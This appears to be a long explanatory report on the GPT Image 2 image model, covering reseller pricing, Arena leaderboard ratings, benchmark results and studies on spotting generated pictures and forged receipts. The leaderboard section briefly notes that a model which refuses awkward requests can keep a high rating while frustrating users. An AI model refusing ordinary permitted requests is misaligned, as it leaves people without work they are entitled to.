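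Artlist sells AI tools to designers and video makers by subscription. On 8 November, Artlist (2026) listed GPT Image 2 at 40 credits for a low-quality picture, 150 for medium and 600 for high. Three of its plans include unlimited low- and medium-quality pictures. For someone who makes hundreds of medium-quality pictures a month, one of these plans could be cheaper than paying OpenAI for each picture.

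GPT Image 2 at high quality is a poor deal on Artlist. A high-quality 4K picture from GPT Image 2.6 costs 190 credits, less than a third of what Artlist charges for one from GPT Image 2. But no unlimited plan includes the 2.5 and 2.6 models, so subscribers have a reason to keep using GPT Image 2 at medium quality.

Artlist offers seven image shapes, none of them a wide banner, and doesn't support masks. Its version of the newest model only goes up to the high quality setting, while OpenAI's 2.6 models also accept xhigh and max. It also limits animated GIFs to 12 frames, compared with OpenAI's 16.

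Magnific's *GPT Image 2 – Text-to-Image API* is meant for developers and also uses credits. A 2K picture costs twice as many credits as a 1K picture, and a 4K picture costs three times as many. Magnific defaults to high quality and applies its own moderation, which customers can't turn off. The API's background field accepts only "opaque" and "auto", so developers can't require a transparent background.

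### What an intermediary adds and takes away

The best reason to use an intermediary is that one account gives access to many models. A team can compare GPT Image 2 with a Google model, or replace it in February, without signing another contract. Some intermediaries also offer better data terms. Cloudflare's *GPT Image 2* lists the model with zero data retention, which normally means the service doesn't store prompts or results after answering. Cloudflare also labels the model "Proxied", meaning it forwards requests to another company, so a buyer should check whether the promise covers OpenAI too.

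Intermediaries can be slow to pass on changes. Cloudflare's documentation said that GPT Image 2 couldn't make transparent backgrounds and recommended gpt-image-1.5 instead. Both the claim and the advice are now out of date.

An intermediary can also make errors harder to understand. It might reduce OpenAI's details about a blocked request to a general failure, and if it has its own filter, the developer may not know which company rejected the picture. A rejection can also cost money. EmpirioLabs' *GPT Image 2* warns that customers still pay when its safety check withholds a finished picture. A buyer can test this by sending the intermediary a harmless request with an invalid size and another request that OpenAI is known to block, then checking the errors and the bill.

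### Unofficial resellers

Many smaller websites sell access to GPT Image 2 without showing that they have an agreement with OpenAI. Some may deliver what they promise, but the buyer can't easily tell which model made a picture, who keeps the prompts or what happens to prepaid money if the site closes.

Every intermediary receives requests at its own address, so having to replace OpenAI's web address with the seller's is not in itself a warning sign. APIYI works this way. It charges OpenAI's list price and adds a bonus of 10% to a $100 prepayment and up to 20% to larger ones, equivalent to discounts of about 9% and up to about 17%. Both are smaller than the 50% discount anyone can get from OpenAI's Batch API for work that isn't urgent.

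A discount from an invented list price deserves more suspicion. Prospolabs advertises GPT Image 2 at roughly 40% off "retail", but the retail prices it quotes aren't OpenAI's.

| Quality | Prospolabs' price | Prospolabs' "retail" price | OpenAI's price, 1024x1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.0072 | $0.012 | $0.006 |
| Medium | $0.028 | $0.047 | $0.053 |
| High | $0.077 | $0.128 | $0.211 |

Prospolabs charges 20% more than OpenAI for the low-quality picture, despite the advertised discount. It charges 64% less for the high-quality one, which is below even OpenAI's Batch price. Prospolabs might have a private discount or be selling at a loss to attract customers. It might also deliver smaller pictures or use a different model. The price alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

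Before paying, a buyer should look for the seller's legal name, its data terms and some evidence of its relationship with OpenAI. It also helps to request a 1536x1024 picture at medium quality, which should arrive at exactly that size and use 1,372 output tokens. A different or missing count is a reason to ask questions. The right count proves little, because a dishonest seller can report any number. Saving a few cents per image isn't worth the risk for confidential pictures or a large prepayment.

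## Reading the human-preference leaderboards

Arena, formerly LM Arena, is a website where people compare the output of AI models without knowing which model made what. GPT Image 2 led its main image ranking from April until September 2026. By late November it was fifth, mostly because newer OpenAI models had passed it. The ranking is good evidence of which pictures people like on sight, but weak evidence of whether a diagram is correct or whether a face will stay recognizable after ten edits.

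### How votes become a rating

On Arena, a user types a prompt, two unnamed models each make a picture from it, and the user votes for the better one. Arena then fits a rating for every model to all the votes. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors that meet in pairs, as DataLearner's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy of the leaderboard, explains. On the usual scale, model A's expected share of the votes against model B is

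P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

Software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. A win over a strong model therefore raises a rating more than a win over a weak one. The ratings also give predictions for pairs that voters have rarely compared. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should win 76% of its votes against C. This assumes that models rank in the same order for everybody, which is only roughly true, since one model may make the best posters and another the best portraits.

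A rating of 1,380 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other models' ratings on the same leaderboard and date, because adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. The margin beside each rating, such as ±4, accounts for chance variation in the votes but not for any difference in taste between Arena's voters and a buyer's customers.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena removes duplicate votes, votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns, and votes where a model's identity leaked before it calculates the rankings. Since February 2026 it has also filtered out noisy or underspecified image prompts. That should make the ranking steadier, but the remaining votes don't fully represent people who write short, vague prompts.

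### The 242-point lead and what became of it

For most of early 2026, OpenAI and Google had traded first place by narrow margins, Arena wrote in a post on X. Then GPT Image 2 arrived on 21 April. Arena announced a rating of 1,512, which put it 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2 and was the largest gap the site had seen. The formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−242/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.248) ≈ 0.80

With its record-breaking lead, GPT Image 2 should have won about four in five votes against Google's model. Someone who made ten pictures with each and compared them in pairs would still have expected to prefer Google's about twice.

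GPT Image 2's lead soon shrank. On 5 May, Arena updated the model's score and said the new one reflected "performance across Arena's full user base". It didn't describe the earlier group of voters or give the size of the change. On 25 May, DataLearner recorded 1,388 for GPT Image 2 and 1,271 for Nano Banana 2. GPT Image 2's score had fallen by 124 points while Nano Banana 2's had risen by one, so a shift of the whole scale can't explain the drop. With a lead of 117 points, GPT Image 2 would be expected to win about two in three votes against Nano Banana 2. Arena's own table for 3 June 2026 has almost the same ratings, 1,384 and 1,269.

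The launch figure was genuine, but it is the wrong one to quote now. Some explanations for it are also doubtful. *A new top banana* (2026), published on a Duke University site, credited the 240-point lead to the model planning a layout before drawing, but votes can't show why people liked a picture. Arena's entry is also the API model at medium quality, whereas the planning and web search that OpenAI advertised belong to Thinking mode in ChatGPT. Of the two models compared, only Google's had web search.

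### The "duct tape" test

Some people voted on the model before they knew its name. Miraflow, a company that sells AI image tools, reported that three anonymous models called packingtape, maskingtape and gaffertape appeared on Arena in early April, and that users nicknamed them "Duct Tape". It also quoted a user who had seen entries called Duct Tape 1, 2 and 3, so the exact labels are uncertain. The link to OpenAI is clear, because an OpenAI presenter at the launch asked the new model to collect social media reactions to the "duct tape" beta, according to TeamDay's *OpenAI Images 2.0*.

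Such tests have become routine. TechBullion traced the tactic to Google, which entered the first Nano Banana under a hidden identity in August 2025. OpenAI did the same in December with Chestnut and Hazelnut, which it released days later as GPT Image 1.5.

Hiding the model's name keeps people from voting for a mediocre picture because it comes from a famous brand. This works less well once enthusiasts try to identify the model and discuss its style, because some will recognise it and may vote for it out of excitement. Anonymity also doesn't control for changes in who votes from week to week.

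A developer that enters three versions can release the one with the highest score, and part of that score will be luck, but the effect is probably small. If all three versions were equally good and each rating had a margin of ±10 points, picking the highest would overstate its quality by about 4 points on average. GPT Image 2 lost 124 points, and the change in voters is a better explanation for a drop that large.

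Testing one model and releasing another is more serious. Meta did this on Arena's text leaderboard in April 2025, when it entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters. Arena replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" what the model was (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, promised to add the public version and tightened its policies. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of an anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release.

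GPT Image 2 is long past that stage. It had more than 110,000 votes by the second half of November, so whatever happened during the tape test can hardly affect its rating today. A subtler problem is that a developer that picks whichever version wins votes will end up with a model that is good at winning votes. Companies have a strong reason to do this when they advertise their rank in headlines, as in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026). Microsoft's model was third when that headline appeared on 26 May and fourth by 3 June.

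### Editing, categories and a second leaderboard

GPT Image 2's lead was always narrower in editing than in making pictures from scratch. At launch Arena put it 125 points ahead of the second-placed model for edits to a single image and 90 ahead for edits that combine several. Those leads imply that it would win 67% and 63% of votes against that model. In Arena's editing table for 12 May 2026, it had 1,467 points for single-image edits, compared with 1,393 for an older OpenAI model and 1,387 for Google's best. People who edit photographs therefore had less reason to switch than people who make pictures from scratch. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI raises its own bar with ChatGPT Images 2.5* reported that GPT Image 2 was third for single-image edits on 9 September, behind the two Images 2.5 models.

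Arena also ranks models by type of picture. Before the launch, OpenAI lagged in lettering. In Arena's text rendering table for 9 April 2026, Google's best model had 1,292 points and OpenAI's had 1,256, while in portraits the two companies were practically tied. According to TeamDay, GPT Image 2 led every category at launch. By late November it ranked fifth overall, and also fifth in Arena's 3D (21 November) and art (29 November) categories.

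Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a separate leaderboard based on blind votes. It tests GPT Image 2 at high quality, while Arena uses medium. Around June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranked GPT Image 2 first with 1,339 points, ahead of GPT Image 1.5 with 1,265 and Nano Banana 2 with 1,255. After Images 2.5 came out in September, GPT Image 2 was third with 1,171. The scale seems to have changed in between, so the gap between models is more useful than the 168-point drop. GPT Image 2 trailed the new leader, Sunburst, by 24 points, which corresponds to Sunburst winning about 53 of every 100 votes between them.

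GPT Image 2 did a little worse in editing. After the September release, it was fifth on Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, behind the 2.5 pair and two Microsoft models, the nearer of which led it by only 3 points. Some of Artificial Analysis' votes come from a panel recruited through Prolific, a service that finds participants for research. Both leaderboards had GPT Image 2 first in image generation before September and third after it, which is reassuring because recruited voters are less likely to be fans of a particular company.

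### How the rank changed after April

In Arena's main ranking, GPT Image 2's rating has barely moved since May. The October and November figures come from Arena's table as it stood between the 2.5 and 2.6 releases, shortly after 2.6, and on 17 November or later. The last column applies the formula to GPT Image 2 and the best model from any other company.

| Date in 2026 | Rank | Rating | Best model from another company | Expected share of votes against it |
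|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April | 1 | 1,512 | Google, 1,270 | 80% |
| 25 May | 1 | 1,388 | Google, 1,271 | 66% |
| 3 June | 1 | 1,384 | Reve, 1,280 | 65% |
| October | 3 | 1,381 | Microsoft, 1,329 | 57% |
| November, soon after Images 2.6 | 5 | 1,382 | Microsoft, 1,330 | 57% |
| 17 November or later | 5 | 1,382 | Microsoft, 1,387 | 49% |

Rivals came closer to GPT Image 2 over the summer but did not catch up. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 entered in second place on 10 August, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). GPT Image 2 kept first place until OpenAI released Images 2.5. On 9 September, The Rundown AI found GPT Image 2 in third place behind Sunburst and Flare, which had only about 3,000 votes each. The two 2.6 models then also entered the top five.

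Other companies took seven months to match GPT Image 2 with Arena's voters. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 was the first outside model to do so. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) records that Arena added it on 17 November. The model's rating had a margin of ±12, so a lead of 5 points is effectively a tie.

The same table is useful to developers who have to leave gpt-image-2 by February. Sunburst 2.6 had 1,410 points, which implies winning about 54% of votes against GPT Image 2. Flare 2.6 had 1,375, too close to GPT Image 2's 1,382 to call. In the art category, Arena listed a median cost per picture of 2 cents for Flare 2.6 and 4 cents for GPT Image 2. A developer who liked the old model's pictures could therefore switch to Flare 2.6 and get similarly popular ones for about half the price.

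### What a vote leaves out

A vote takes a few seconds, and most people will use them to judge whether the picture looks good and roughly matches the prompt. Few will check the dates on a timeline or count the bones in an anatomical drawing. A wrong phone number would make a beautiful poster useless, but it may not lower the model's score on Arena.

Even careful viewers can be generous. TeamDay summarised a launch-day review by someone from Arena, who found that the model handled the "distracted boyfriend" meme "completely perfectly" where competitors failed. Yet the reviewer also noted that the gaze, which the joke depends on, went in the wrong direction, and saw small inconsistencies when the model redrew a scene from another angle.

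BudgetPixel's *GPT Image 2 in the AI Image Arena* (2026) shows that a popular image model can rank much lower for following prompts. BudgetPixel sells AI images and runs its own blind votes. On 12 October, GPT Image 2 ranked third of 25 models overall and first for glamour pictures, but ninth for following the prompt. The category ranks are rough because they come from a total of 3,879 votes, but a buyer with strict briefs should still give more weight to the prompt-following rank than to the overall rank.

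BudgetPixel also recorded 26 content-policy refusals, separately from the ratings. People can vote only on images the model produces, so a model that refuses awkward requests may keep a high rating while frustrating users.

The leaderboards also don't measure how well a model handles repeated edits. Arena's multi-image category tests whether a model can combine several uploaded pictures, so a good result there doesn't show that a face will stay the same through a long series of changes. The main ranking also leaves out price, which Arena plots against score on a separate chart. In the art category on 29 November, MAI-Image-2.7 scored one point more than GPT Image 2 and cost a cent less, so GPT Image 2 was not among the best choices for its price.

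A leaderboard is most useful for drawing up a shortlist. A team can then compare those models blind on its own prompts, with reviewers marking factual mistakes and broken instructions separately from taste. A 28-point rating gap means the higher-rated model is expected to win 54 of 100 comparisons, but with that many comparisons the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Confirming a difference that small would take around 600 comparisons. If a team sees no clear difference after 100, it can reasonably choose on price and speed.

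## What benchmark tests show about knowledge, reasoning and composition

GPT Image 2 beat 17 other image models in a broad benchmark from May 2026, but it completed only about one in ten tasks in a much harder one that October. It does best at design work such as posters and game art. It often fails at anatomy, exact counts and physical logic, as do its rivals. Neither benchmark includes results for Thinking mode, which may do better on tasks that need facts or calculation.

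### How a picture becomes a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the results. Most large benchmarks use software to do the scoring because people are slow, expensive and, according to *WeGenBench*, easily swayed at first glance by a striking style.

Benchmarks commonly score pictures with a checklist. The prompt "a red cup to the left of a blue book" becomes a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a cup and whether it is red. A judge model answers them, and the score is the share of yes answers, sometimes with extra weight on important questions. Developers can see which questions got a no, but a picture can get a yes on every question and still look wrong as a whole.

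A judge model can also look at the whole picture, list its faults and deduct points. *WeGenBench* compared this method and the checklist with people's choices between pairs of pictures. When they picked a winner, the checklist agreed with people 66% of the time and the deductions 71%, while guessing would give 50%. Averaged over many prompts, the same scores ranked 16 models almost as people did, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.91, where 1 means the same order. Errors on single pictures partly cancel out in an average, so a judge that is unreliable on single pictures can still rank models well.

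Averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every picture. Judge models that mark out of ten tend to give most pictures a 7 or 8, which hides differences. When choosing between two pictures, judge models may report faults that aren't there, or favour the picture on one side. Researchers can reduce the bias towards one side by swapping the pictures and asking again.

### Why GenEval no longer separates strong models

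GenEval, from 2023, uses short prompts to test basic skills such as drawing two objects, counting them and putting them in the right place. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that scores have risen from 0.61 at the benchmark's launch to about 0.90 for recent models. These scores are near the top of the scale, so a better model has little room to score higher.

GenEval can also rank models in the wrong order. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates the team's own open model, reports a GenEval score of 0.87 for the original Qwen-Image and only 0.75 for its successor, Qwen-Image 2512. On the newer Qwen-Image-Bench, the successor leads by 51.32 to 48.48 with English prompts.

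DPG-Bench, which tests models on long descriptions, has a similar problem. The top five models in Chen and colleagues' table score within half a point of one another. The researchers include both tests only for comparison with earlier research.

### Qwen-Image-Bench, a broad test from a competitor

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. Two language models drafted prompts, and professional artists rewrote or rejected the weak ones. A judge model checked each picture for up to 56 details, such as anatomy, fonts and how objects touch.

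Each detail gets 0 for a clear defect, 60 for acceptable work or 100 for excellent work. The software leaves out details that don't apply and averages the rest into scores for narrow skills, then for five areas, and finally into an overall score. If every picture were acceptable but none excellent, the model would score 60, so a score of 65 doesn't mean that 65% of the pictures were right.

This table shows the results with Chinese prompts, plus GPT Image 2's scores with English ones.

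| Area | GPT Image 1 | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 2 | Best model from another company | GPT Image 2, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.34 | 55.14 | 58.65 | Nano Banana Pro, 55.67 | 59.09 |
| Aesthetics | 55.09 | 60.88 | 67.53 | Nano Banana 2, 61.08 | 68.48 |
| Following the prompt | 56.28 | 61.72 | 65.85 | Nano Banana 2, 62.40 | 65.78 |
| Real-world fidelity | 48.14 | 53.95 | 57.38 | Nano Banana 2, 54.28 | 59.40 |
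| Creative generation | 55.78 | 66.35 | 75.23 | Nano Banana 2, 67.05 | 75.34 |
| Overall | 54.07 | 59.65 | 64.69 | Nano Banana 2, 59.82 | 65.23 |

Chen and colleagues reprinted the three overall scores for OpenAI's models from Qwen-Image-Bench, so their paper is not independent evidence for those scores.

GPT Image 2 led in all five areas, most clearly in creative generation. That name is a little misleading, because the area covers accurate text, fonts and layout as well as storytelling and design. The model's highest detailed scores were for graphic design and game design, both above 90. An average of 91.8 for game design is possible only if at least 79% of the pictures earned the top mark.

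The same arithmetic shows how bad the worst details were. If no picture earned more than 60, an average of 20.9 means that about 35% were acceptable and 65% had a clear defect. Any excellent pictures would push the failure rate higher still. Li and colleagues give the best score that any of the 18 models achieved on five especially hard details, so GPT Image 2 must have failed at least this often:

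| Detail | Best score by any model | Minimum share with a clear defect |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 20.9 | About 65% |
| Physical logic | 31.9 | About 47% |
| Structure of objects | 41.9 | About 30% |
| Animals | 42.6 | About 29% |
| Contact between things | 43.3 | About 28% |

The judge model is probably stricter than a casual viewer, because it was trained on more than 130,000 pictures marked by 80 people with art-school degrees. At least three of them marked each picture, without knowing which model made it. The judge's ranking of the 18 models correlated at 0.92 with the experts' ranking for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English. This supports the order of the models, but it doesn't show how often the judge is right about a hand in a single picture.

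Li and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and the judge is a Qwen model. But Alibaba's own Qwen Image 2.0 Pro came only fifth in both languages, so there is no obvious bias toward Alibaba's models. OpenAI's lead of nearly five points is fairly strong evidence because it comes from a competitor's benchmark.

### GenOlympiad, an exam built to be failed

Hu, Bell and Zheng, of the Australian National University and the design company Canva, wanted to find where the best models fail. They used AI to help write 801 prompts, each with at least one strict condition that anyone can check. One prompt asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun, and another asks for 23 dice that add up to 131.

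The scoring starts with easy questions, such as whether the dice are visible, and a picture that fails one gets zero. For most hard questions, software then marks the evidence on the picture with boxes or lines, such as a box around every die. A judge model checks the marks, and an ordinary program does the counting and adding. The judge model's answers matched people's on 107 of 117 hard questions with the marks, compared with 80 when it was asked directly.

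The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which a picture met every hard condition. Nano Banana Pro had the highest score among the image models.

| Area | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 20.8 | 41.5 |
| Symbols, such as circuits and sheet music | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| Instructions that defy common sense | 14.0 | 27.8 |
| Space and 3D | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Consistency across a picture | 8.8 | 24.4 |
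| Physics | 6.1 | 13.1 |
| Calculation | 5.6 | 38.1 |
| World knowledge | 5.4 | 10.5 |
| Quantities and measurements | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Overall | 10.2 | 23.9 |

With partial credit, GPT Image 2 scored 23.4 and Nano Banana Pro 40.0. Under strict scoring, GPT Image 1.5 scored 6.0 and GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst 14.9, so OpenAI's models have improved with each release.

Nano Banana Pro's lead over GPT Image 2 is partly a result of how Hu and colleagues chose the tasks. They started with about 1,600 ideas and removed those that were too easy for five models, which included GPT Image 2 but not Nano Banana Pro. They also gave the AI that proposed tasks handwritten examples of typical GPT Image 2 failures, and a separate list of prompts to avoid consisted of ones GPT Image 2 had solved. But Nano Banana Pro also beat GPT Image 2.5, which wasn't used for filtering, so its lead over GPT Image 2 may well be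 real, though smaller than it looks.

With about 800 tasks, chance alone can move a score of 10 by about two points either way, so GPT Image 2 is practically level with Nano Banana 2, which scored 12.4. Scores for single areas are much less certain. When the researchers ran GPT Image 2.5 twice, its total barely changed, from 14.9 to 14.2, but its score for symbols fell from 20.5 to 13.5.

Hu and colleagues report that GPT Image 2 has a strict score of 74.6% on GenExam, an earlier test with questions from school and university subjects such as biology and music. Its strict score of 10.2 also doesn't mean that it fails nine out of ten ordinary prompts.

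Their trial prompts give a better idea of the model's limits. GPT Image 2 correctly drew three meshing gears after one of them had made a full turn. It also reversed the order of four objects in a mirror, along with the text on one of them. It failed to draw a maze with exactly three solutions, an earphone cable passing over and then under a pen, or a bunch of keys visible only in a mirror. These informal trials suggest that the model handles one clear spatial rule better than several conditions that must agree across the picture.

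For an exact diagram, it may be better to have a language model write code that draws it than to use an image model. Hu and colleagues also tested this approach, using GPT-6 Astra with web search. It got a strict score of 40.5, well above every image model, though its pictures were less attractive than those of GPT Image 2.5.

### Was the error in knowledge, reasoning or drawing?

One of the trial prompts GPT Image 2 failed was for exactly 37 red M&M's scattered on a wooden table, all clearly separated, with nothing else in the picture.

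A model trained on this many pictures should know what a red M&M and a wooden table look like. The task also requires no reasoning, because the prompt gives the number. So the error was in drawing exactly 37 separate sweets.

The scattering probably makes this harder. Hu and colleagues had an AI propose tasks and told it to avoid exact counts in regular layouts, because models don't fail at those. Someone who needs 37 sweets could therefore ask for five rows of seven and a last row of two.

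The dice add a reasoning step. If all 23 showed a six, the total would be 138, which is seven too many. Sixteen sixes and seven fives make 96 + 35 = 131. A model given only the total has to find such a combination before it can draw it. A tester can find the cause of a failure by putting the combination in the prompt. If the picture is now right, the problem was reasoning. If it shows 22 dice, the model can't draw the combination even when given it. A tester can check for missing knowledge in the same way, by adding the fact to the prompt and trying again.

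Hu and colleagues did this on a large scale with GPT Image 2.5. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, rewrite the prompts before the image model received them.

| Area | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Text | 30.4 | 62.2 |
| Quantities and measurements | 13.2 | 24.3 |
| Space and 3D | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| Overall | 14.9 | 33.0 |

When a better reasoner rewrote the prompt, most calculation failures disappeared but most counting failures remained. Rewriting did not help with 3D, where a written description may not specify how every edge and shadow should fall.

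This is also the best available hint about how much the planning in Thinking mode might help, though GPT Image 2 may not respond to rewritten prompts the same way as GPT Image 2.5. Li and colleagues and Hu and colleagues name GPT Image 2 but don't give a mode or quality setting. If they used it without a separate reasoning model, their results may be a poor guide to how Thinking mode handles a calculation or a fact it can look up. They are a better guide to counting and 3D, where planning seems to help less.

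### KnowVis and the limits of judge models

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pictures respect facts that the prompt leaves out. For example, a picture of a convex lens has to show parallel rays of light coming together. The study tested ten models, none of them OpenAI's, so it has no score for GPT Image 2, but it helps explain failures like those in GenOlympiad.

The benchmark has 1,622 prompts about single points of knowledge and 550 more open-ended ones. On the single-point prompts, a picture passes only if it gets every required item right. Nano Banana 2 came first on the 240 prompts used for the ranking, but it had web and image search switched on, which may explain part of its success. The researchers work for Kling AI, whose own image model came ninth. Midjourney V7 came last, although it makes attractive pictures.

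Models were better at drawing the right objects than at connecting them with the right arrows, labels and formulas. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the prompts to include the facts, the pass rate rose from 27% to 41%. Supplying facts is therefore worthwhile, though most pictures still failed.

They also checked their judge model against people on 480 pictures. It agreed with them on 94.5% of the individual questions but missed about a fifth of the errors. Their figures imply that about 21% of the answers should have been failures and that the judge marked only about 18% as failures, so it made the models look slightly better than they were. Agreement on complete pictures was lower, at 88%, because one wrong answer can change the result for a whole picture.

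The same judge with the same settings did worse in a second run, agreeing on 91.7% of questions and 83.5% of pictures, but the top two models stayed the same and no model moved by more than two places. GenOlympiad's judge had the opposite bias, failing 13 of the 187 answers that people passed and passing only 4 of the 178 that people failed. The pass rates in such studies are therefore less reliable than the rankings.

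### How to run your own test

Because a published benchmark can't show how often a museum will get a usable floor plan, the museum would need to test the model on its own jobs, which takes a day or two.

About 40 prompts from real work, including some that have caused trouble, are a good starting point for a test. Writing down what each picture must contain before generating anything makes it harder to relax the rules for a beautiful result. It also helps to have someone else check that the prompts are possible to satisfy. One of Hu and colleagues' trial prompts, at least in the published translation, specifies exactly eight objects but lists ten.

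To compare models, you can send every prompt to each model five times with the same size and quality setting, record the exact model name and date, keep every picture, and count refusals as failures. At medium quality, 200 square pictures from GPT Image 2 cost about $11.

Then a colleague labels the files with random numbers and mixes the models' pictures together. The people scoring see the prompt and the list of requirements but not the model's name. They mark each picture as a pass or a fail and note whether a failure looks like missing knowledge, bad reasoning or bad drawing. Two people should score the same 50 pictures separately. If they often disagree, the requirements are too vague. A judge model can do some of the scoring, but only after someone has compared its marks with people's on those 50 pictures.

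To find the margin of error, first work out the pass rate for each prompt, such as 80% if four of five pictures passed. Then calculate

margin = 2 × s / √k

where k is the number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of their pass rates, a measure of how much they vary that any spreadsheet can calculate. Suppose the average pass rate is 70% and s is 36 percentage points. With 40 prompts, the margin is 2 × 36 / √40, or about 11 points, so the true rate for this kind of work is probably between 59% and 81%.

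Treating all 200 pictures as independent would give a margin of 6.5 points, which is too small because five failures on one difficult prompt mostly reflect that prompt's difficulty. Adding prompts therefore reduces the margin more than adding attempts per prompt. Using 160 prompts with the same variation would halve it.

The same formula can be used to compare two models by applying it to the difference between their pass rates on each prompt. If the new model does 10 points better on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin is about 9.5 points. The new model is probably better, but the improvement could be from almost nothing to nearly 20 points.

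## Telling generated images from photographs by eye and by software

People and software both fail to recognize many GPT Image 2 pictures as generated, especially pictures of tables and of receipts in which only a few characters are fake. Checkers usually learn more by tracing a picture's source than by studying the picture, and a detector's result should never be the only evidence.

### How realistic the pictures are

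At launch, OpenAI warned that without safeguards, the "heightened realism" of Images 2.0 could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events. Zewde, Ren and colleagues wrote in *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild* (2026) that the boundary between photographs and synthetic pictures "has never been more difficult to discern". Neither source is neutral, since OpenAI sells the model and Zewde and Ren work with Scam AI, a company that builds fraud detectors.

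Zewde and colleagues collected 10,217 pictures that people posted on X in the model's first week. Faces appeared in 59% of them, but only 14% were photorealistic portraits, so a test that uses only such portraits leaves out most of these pictures. A third of the pictures were posters, infographics and other text graphics, and software found legible text in 82% of the collection.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *TextRich* that garbled words used to give away generated receipts and screenshots. They used GPT Image 2 to make 6,109 posters, charts, receipts, tables and app screens, and warn that such pictures can closely resemble real documents. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show a subtler kind of fake in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, where an image model changed only one key detail of an existing picture. When they asked another AI model whether the picture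 was authentic, it failed to recognise the fake.

A fake like this does harm when somebody accepts it as a record. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of an accounts team that treats a payment screenshot as proof of payment without checking the transaction records. They also cite Chinese press reports from April 2026 about fake corporate notices and altered identity documents, but don't link those cases to GPT Image 2.

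### What people can spot

The most direct evidence on GPT Image 2 comes from a test in which researchers used the model to replace totals, dates and transaction numbers in more than 3,000 receipts and business forms, matching the surrounding lighting and texture. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between two answers, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. Scam AI lists the forgeries among its own datasets, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The edits were also very small, and people might do better with a fully generated image.

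People did better with portraits from an older OpenAI model. *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used judgements from 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69. Each person saw ten photographs, five portraits from ChatGPT-4o and five from Google's Imagen 3. They were right 85% of the time overall and recognised 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits as generated. Overall accuracy was 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for people in their sixties.

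Kim and colleagues then gave almost the same portraits to 19 vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. None of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 clearly beat people in their twenties, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in July, scoring 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 recognised every generated portrait, but it also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as generated. When the researchers repeated the test with different practice examples, the models' answers changed at least once for about a quarter of the portraits.

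The portraits date from July 2025, so these percentages don't apply to GPT Image 2. OpenAI's warning about realism suggests that people may now catch fewer than 80%. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators, including OpenAI's 2025 image model, and found that faces from newer generators were not necessarily harder to detect. Each generator has its own typical flaws, and those of an older generator may be less noticeable than those of a newer one.

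Pictures of objects may be harder to judge than faces. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and damaged goods. They had six image models make a counterpart to each and showed the pictures to 136 lay people, who were right 64.8% of the time. For images from the two most convincing models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image and Flux 2 Max, accuracy was 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than chance.

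The dispute study included GPT Image 1.5 but not GPT Image 2. However, GPT Image 2 beat Gemini 3 Pro Image, the model behind Nano Banana Pro, on real-world fidelity in Qwen-Image-Bench, so people would probably not find its dented cars much easier to recognise as generated.

Training helps somewhat. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with 50 generated pictures and seven real ones. Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 different ones after it. Accuracy rose from 72% by 9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 15 points.

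The analysts improved mostly by calling fewer real photographs fake, which is encouraging because earlier courses tended to make people suspicious of everything. But the experiment took place in 2024 with pictures from older generators, so the same lesson may not work on GPT Image 2. Guo and colleagues also found that training improved accuracy in most of their tests, usually more when it covered the flaws of one generator. When 342 of their participants came back five months later, their accuracy had not dropped significantly.

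### How software does on GPT Image 2

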